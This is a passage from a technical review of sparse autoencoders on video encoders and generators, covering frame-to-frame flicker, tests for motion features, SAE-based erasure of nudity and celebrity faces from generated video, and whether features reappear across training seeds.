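$$z=\sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\mathrm{dec}}z+b_{\mathrm{dec}},\qquad \mathcal{L}=\|h-\hat h\|^2+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}(z)$$

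The code $z$ has many more entries than $h$, and $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. Each entry is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Researchers usually call the pair a feature. In the older variant, $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero and the penalty is the sum of the entries. TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ largest entries and need no penalty. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (Tjitrahardja, 2026) turned vectors of 1,024 numbers into codes with 16,384 entries, at most 32 of them nonzero.

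Training an SAE needs no labels and leaves the video model unchanged. If the model generates video, a researcher can change a feature and see how the video changes. This check doesn't work on V-JEPA, an encoder that only turns video into vectors. It learns by predicting the vectors of hidden parts of a clip and deliberately has no pixel decoder (*Probing the Latent World*, 2026), so researchers can't generate video from its features.

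Without sparsity, the objective would allow any rotation of the directions, as factor analysis does. Suppose "red sleeve" and "raised arm" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and a patch contains only the first, with strength 1. The true dictionary represents the patch with one latent and a penalty of 1. A dictionary rotated by 45 degrees needs two latents of strength 0.71 each, which raises the penalty to 1.41, as with SlowVAE's moving ball. With the rotated dictionary, a TopK SAE with $k=1$ would lose half of the vector's squared length.

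Sparsity therefore favours the true directions if the things they stand for seldom occur together. This is an assumption about the footage, much like SlowVAE's assumption that few factors change at once between frames, but in an ordinary SAE it concerns only the contents of a single patch, not how they change over time.

The same preference can merge factors that always occur together. If swords appear in the footage only while someone swings them, separate latents for the sword and the swing have a total penalty of 2, while a single combined latent has a penalty of 1.41. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery of the true features only under extreme sparsity, when a vector almost never contains more than one of them. Tjitrahardja's SAE allowed 32 latents to be active per patch.

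The reconstruction error adds another assumption, because it determines which parts of the activations get latents. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) studies this on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates still images, so "temporal" refers to denoising steps, not to video frames. Activations at neighbouring steps are so similar that an ordinary SAE spends many latents on content that carries over. Yeung and colleagues predicted each step's activations from the previous step's and trained their SAE on what the prediction missed. It explained 31% of the variance in these residuals, compared with 18% for an ordinary SAE, but 47% of the variance in the raw activations, compared with 58%. Appearance carries over similarly between video frames, so a similar change might lead a video SAE to devote more latents to movement.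 None of the video studies below tried it.

### Features that flicker

In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) trained SAEs on two encoders and used neither for generation. VideoMAE learned from video by filling in hidden patches, and DINOv2 is an image model that processes each frame separately. The main dataset was Something-Something v2, which contains short clips of hands doing things with objects. Each SAE had 6,144 latents, with 64 active per patch.

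They conclude that ordinary SAEs found features that each respond to a single concept, such as a flat surface or a hand pushing something off a table. Their evidence is a score that measures how similar the clips that most activate a feature are to each other. When similarity was measured with each feature's own encoder, VideoMAE's features scored about 0.97 and DINOv2's about 0.36. When it was measured with a third model, CLIP, both scored about 0.68, so the gap came largely from the choice of model used to measure similarity. The features also matched actions poorly. Of the eight clips that most activated a feature, an average of 1.36 shared the most common action label among them, and the lowest possible value is 1.

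The features did not last from frame to frame. An SAE encodes each patch separately, so a tiny change in the picture can alter which 64 latents are the largest. A feature for a pushing hand might be active in frame 3, vanish in frame 4 and return in frame 6. Dokme and Vishwanath measured the correlation between a feature's values in neighbouring frames. For DINOv2, it fell from 0.435 in the raw activations to 0.277 in the SAE's code.

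The remedy is an extra loss term that pulls together the codes of the same patch position in consecutive frames and pushes away the codes of other patches. In some versions, a fifth of the latents must also reconstruct the vector on their own. The last column below gives the accuracy of a simple classifier that predicted the action from the code.

| Code for DINOv2 activations | Variance reconstructed | Correlation between frames | Action accuracy |
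|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | – | 0.435 | 17.4% |
| Ordinary SAE | 45.4% | 0.277 | 19.1% |
| Ordinary SAE, smoothed afterwards | – | 0.280 | 7.1% |
| Extra loss term | 32.0% | 0.299 | 20.2% |
| Extra loss term and grouped latents | 33.4% | 0.360 | 20.4% |
| The same, tuned for steadiness | 28.1% | 0.462 | 20.0% |

The remedy works, but its steadiest version reconstructs only 28% of the variance, compared with 45% for the ordinary SAE. The extra loss term also assumes that things stay in place. When a hand moves across the frame, the term pairs the patch that showed the hand with a patch that now shows the table, and rewards the SAE for giving them similar codes. Dokme and Vishwanath suspect that camera movement explains the smaller gains on Kinetics-400, a more varied set of action videos.

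The accuracy column is of little use for judging the dictionary. In a control that kept the decoder's directions frozen at random values and trained only the encoder, accuracy was 19.6%, against 19.7% for a learned dictionary.

### Whether SAE features separate motion from appearance

A feature that is active whenever a ball rolls left may respond to leftward motion, or only to a ball in certain positions. *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* (Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich, 2026) describes a way to tell these apart, using 3,000 rendered clips of a white ball moving over a grey background. The starting positions were random and could lie outside the picture, so the ball was equally likely to be anywhere on screen in every frame. A feature that depends only on the ball's current position therefore has the same average activation in every frame, and its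 covariance with the ball's speed, velocity or acceleration within a clip must average zero over many clips. If the measured average differs significantly from zero, the feature must use more than the current frame.

Li and colleagues applied the test to SAEs on three video encoders. As a check, they also tested DINOv2, which processes frames one at a time and cannot represent motion. The test flagged none of its features. They then removed the flagged directions from each video encoder's activations and measured how well the encoder still classified actions in 1,740 clips from Something-Something v2.

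| Encoder | Features flagged as motion | Accuracy before | Flagged features removed | Features with no sign of motion removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, fine-tuned on the actions | 109 of 6,144 | 62.9% | 57.2% | 60.2% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 62 of 8,192 | 68.1% | 57.8% | 54.0% |
| TimeSformer, fine-tuned on the actions | 16 of 6,144 | 49.5% | 46.0% | 45.5% |

Few features passed, but most were not active on clips of a plain ball, so the true number may be larger. A flagged feature can respond to appearance as well as motion. VideoMAE was the only model in which removing the motion features did the most harm. Li and colleagues suggest that static features may be enough to recognise many actions, because later parts of a network can combine them across frames.

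SAE features lack the guarantee that comes from sharing one static code across a clip, because the SAE computes a value for every patch in every frame. Even a perfect "red shirt" feature is active wherever the shirt appears in each frame, so its values trace the wearer's path. Copying all the appearance features from one clip into another would therefore copy some of the movement too, so the swap test has no direct equivalent for SAE features.

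Researchers have also divided generators by their existing components. *Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads* (2026) examines the attention heads of video diffusion transformers. These heads determine how much each patch draws on the others. Some mainly relate patches within a frame, and others relate patches across frames. The cross-frame heads followed movement more accurately, but they followed both objects and the background, so choosing them would probably not separate camera movement from object movement.

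### How the features get their names

In a model built to separate static and dynamic codes, the two codes have names before training, though their individual entries do not. SAE latents all start unnamed. Tjitrahardja tried to name some for V-JEPA 2, an encoder, using first-person clips from the Ego4D collection. Half of the 5,000 clips contain a physical change to an object, and annotators marked the frame where the change begins. Tjitrahardja selected the ten latents whose activation rose most around that frame and reviewed five clips for each. Five latents got tentative descriptions, such as a hand repositioning an object or applying force to it. The other five remained ambiguous.

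These names are less convincing because Tjitrahardja chose review clips in which the latent peaked close to the marked frame. First-person footage of that moment will usually show hands working on an object, whichever latent the reviewer is studying. A better check would mix in clips where hands are at work but the latent is inactive, then ask people to pick out the active ones. The latents also didn't track when the change happened. The strongest correlation between a latent's peak and the marked frame was 0.15, and by chance alone the largest of 16,384 correlations over 1,000 clips would be about 0.13.

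A classifier detected the changes somewhat better from the SAE's codes than from the raw activations (an area under the ROC curve of 0.751 against 0.702, where guessing gives 0.5). The comparison used a single split of the data, and given the control with random directions, it's weak evidence that the features are meaningful.

Another problem is that an average clip activated 1,162 different latents, far more than the three to five sliders that Dang and colleagues recommend showing at once. Language models can name thousands of features, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that automatic explanations of SAE features could score highly even when the SAEs were applied to an untrained, randomly initialised language model. A plausible name therefore does not show that a feature reflects something the model has learned.

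### Removing a concept from generated video

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EraseSAE*, tried to stop two text-to-video models, CogVideoX-5B and HunyuanVideo, from producing nudity or the faces of five celebrities while leaving the rest of each video alone. The nudity rate, measured by automatic detection, fell from 28.25% to 2.62% on CogVideoX and from 68.13% to 7.13% on HunyuanVideo. An automatic celebrity detector's average recognition rate for the targeted person fell from 63.4% to 8.0% on CogVideoX and from 67.1% to 19.2% on HunyuanVideo.

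Wang and colleagues measured how much of each video survived the edit by comparing it with the original using structural similarity, which is 100 for identical pictures. For nudity, the scores were 74.99 and 65.69, compared with 47.02 and 60.67 for the best earlier methods. The right kinds of object still appeared almost as often as before. When one celebrity was erased, the detector still recognised the other four in 58.6% of CogVideoX clips and 61.5% of HunyuanVideo clips, a few points below the original models.

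Three features of the design limit what this result says about ordinary SAEs:

- The concepts came first. The SAE has one branch for the scene and another for the target concepts, with a block of latents reserved for each. Masks taken from the generator's own attention to the concept's name showed the SAE where each concept was during training.
- The latents mostly serve to locate the concept. The method uses them to mark a region of the video, then steers the generator towards a harmless alternative prompt inside that region. Simply subtracting the latents lowered HunyuanVideo's nudity rate only to 51.30%.
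- The split is between a concept and its surroundings. The scene branch holds the background, the lighting and the movement together, so the method does not separate appearance from motion.

An ordinary SAE in the same pipeline still reduced the nudity rate to 12.76%, with a similarity of 56.97, but its latents were much less selective for individual celebrities than those of the full design. On average, 37% of the activation of the latents chosen for one celebrity came from that person's clips, compared with 76% for the full design. The figure would be 20% if the latents did not distinguish the five celebrities. The full design's training loss penalises a latent for responding to the wrong celebrity, which probably explains much of the improvement.

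### Whether two runs find the same features

SAEs, like VAEs, can divide the same data differently when trained with different seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. The runs shared 30% of their features. Larger SAEs seem to share a smaller fraction of their features between runs. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features with a match in another run fell from 91.8% with 512 latents to 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768, although the largest SAE also allowed twice as many active latents.

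Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the language model GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half reappeared in nearly every run and about a tenth in almost none. The unstable features mattered less for reconstruction and for GPT-2's predictions. Together, they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, which suggests that each run found different axes within it, like the rotated codes of wall and floor colour. In a test with known features, the ones confined to a shared plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

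Their definition of a match is generous. Two features match if the cosine between their directions is at least 0.7, and the cosine of 45 degrees is 0.707. Two dictionaries that differ by a 45-degree rotation of a pair of features would therefore count as agreeing, even though a person would name the rotated features differently from the originals.

The older SAEs with a sum penalty were far more stable than TopK SAEs in this study. About 0.3% to 0.6% of their features almost never reappeared, compared with 5% to 12% for TopK. They also reconstructed less of the activations at similar sparsity. Paulo and Belrose also found TopK less stable, but other researchers have found it more consistent than the older SAEs.

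For images, *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports a similarity of only about 0.5 between TopK dictionaries trained on DINOv2 with four seeds. It reports much better agreement when every direction is constrained to be an average of real data points. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) traced this gain to all the runs starting from the same dictionary. Ordinary TopK SAEs that started from that dictionary agreed even better, with a distance between runs of 0.068, against 0.243 for the proposed method and 0.433 for ordinary SAEs with random starts. When both methods had random starts on a language model, the proposed method converged more slowly than an ordinary SAE. Anyone comparing runs should check that they began from different dictionaries.

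*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that for any SAE with certain dictionaries, another SAE with the same dictionary reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. In two TopK runs on DINOv2, matched directions had an average cosine of 0.84, but the sets of latents active on the same image patch had an intersection over union of 0.52, or roughly 27 shared latents out of 40.

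Several theorems give conditions under which the features should be unique. The classical condition, which *Position* (2025) describes, is that any $2k$ directions in the dictionary are linearly independent, where $k$ is the number of active latents. If two different codes gave the same vector, their difference would be a combination of at most $2k$ directions that adds up to zero, which the condition rules out. A dictionary that contains a direction and its exact opposite violates the condition, and Nelson and colleagues report that trained SAEs often contain nearly opposite pairs. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that features are identifiable even when their number is unknown, provided that each data point contains only a few of them and some further conditions hold.

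Nelson and colleagues prove a version of this result for trained SAEs. They assume that two runs reconstruct almost perfectly, that the features active in any pair of inputs are nearly perpendicular, that no two features always occur together, and that the code values vary enough. The two dictionaries and their codes then agree, apart from order and sign, up to an error that vanishes as the reconstruction becomes exact. A modified SAE based on this theory had an overlap of 0.997 on synthetic data but only 0.356 on DINOv2, where a simpler version reached 0.585.

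The SAEs on video encoders are far from meeting the first condition. Tjitrahardja's reconstructs 71% of the variance, and Dokme and Vishwanath's ordinary one reconstructs 45%. The steadiest SAE reconstructs only 28%, so reducing the flicker may make the features less reproducible. Dokme and Vishwanath trained with three seeds, and action accuracy varied by at most 0.3 percentage points. But different dictionaries can reach the same accuracy, and none of the video studies above reports how many features matched between runs.

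That measurement would take little compute, because Dokme and Vishwanath trained an ordinary SAE in about 30 minutes on one GPU. It would also be an easier test than the equivalent one for built-in codes, because both SAEs would be trained on the same video model, whereas two runs of a model like DiffSDA start from scratch and can learn different representations of the video itself. A fair comparison would require retraining the video model too, then matching the SAE features of the two versions by the clips that activate them, since the directions inside separately trained models need not correspond.
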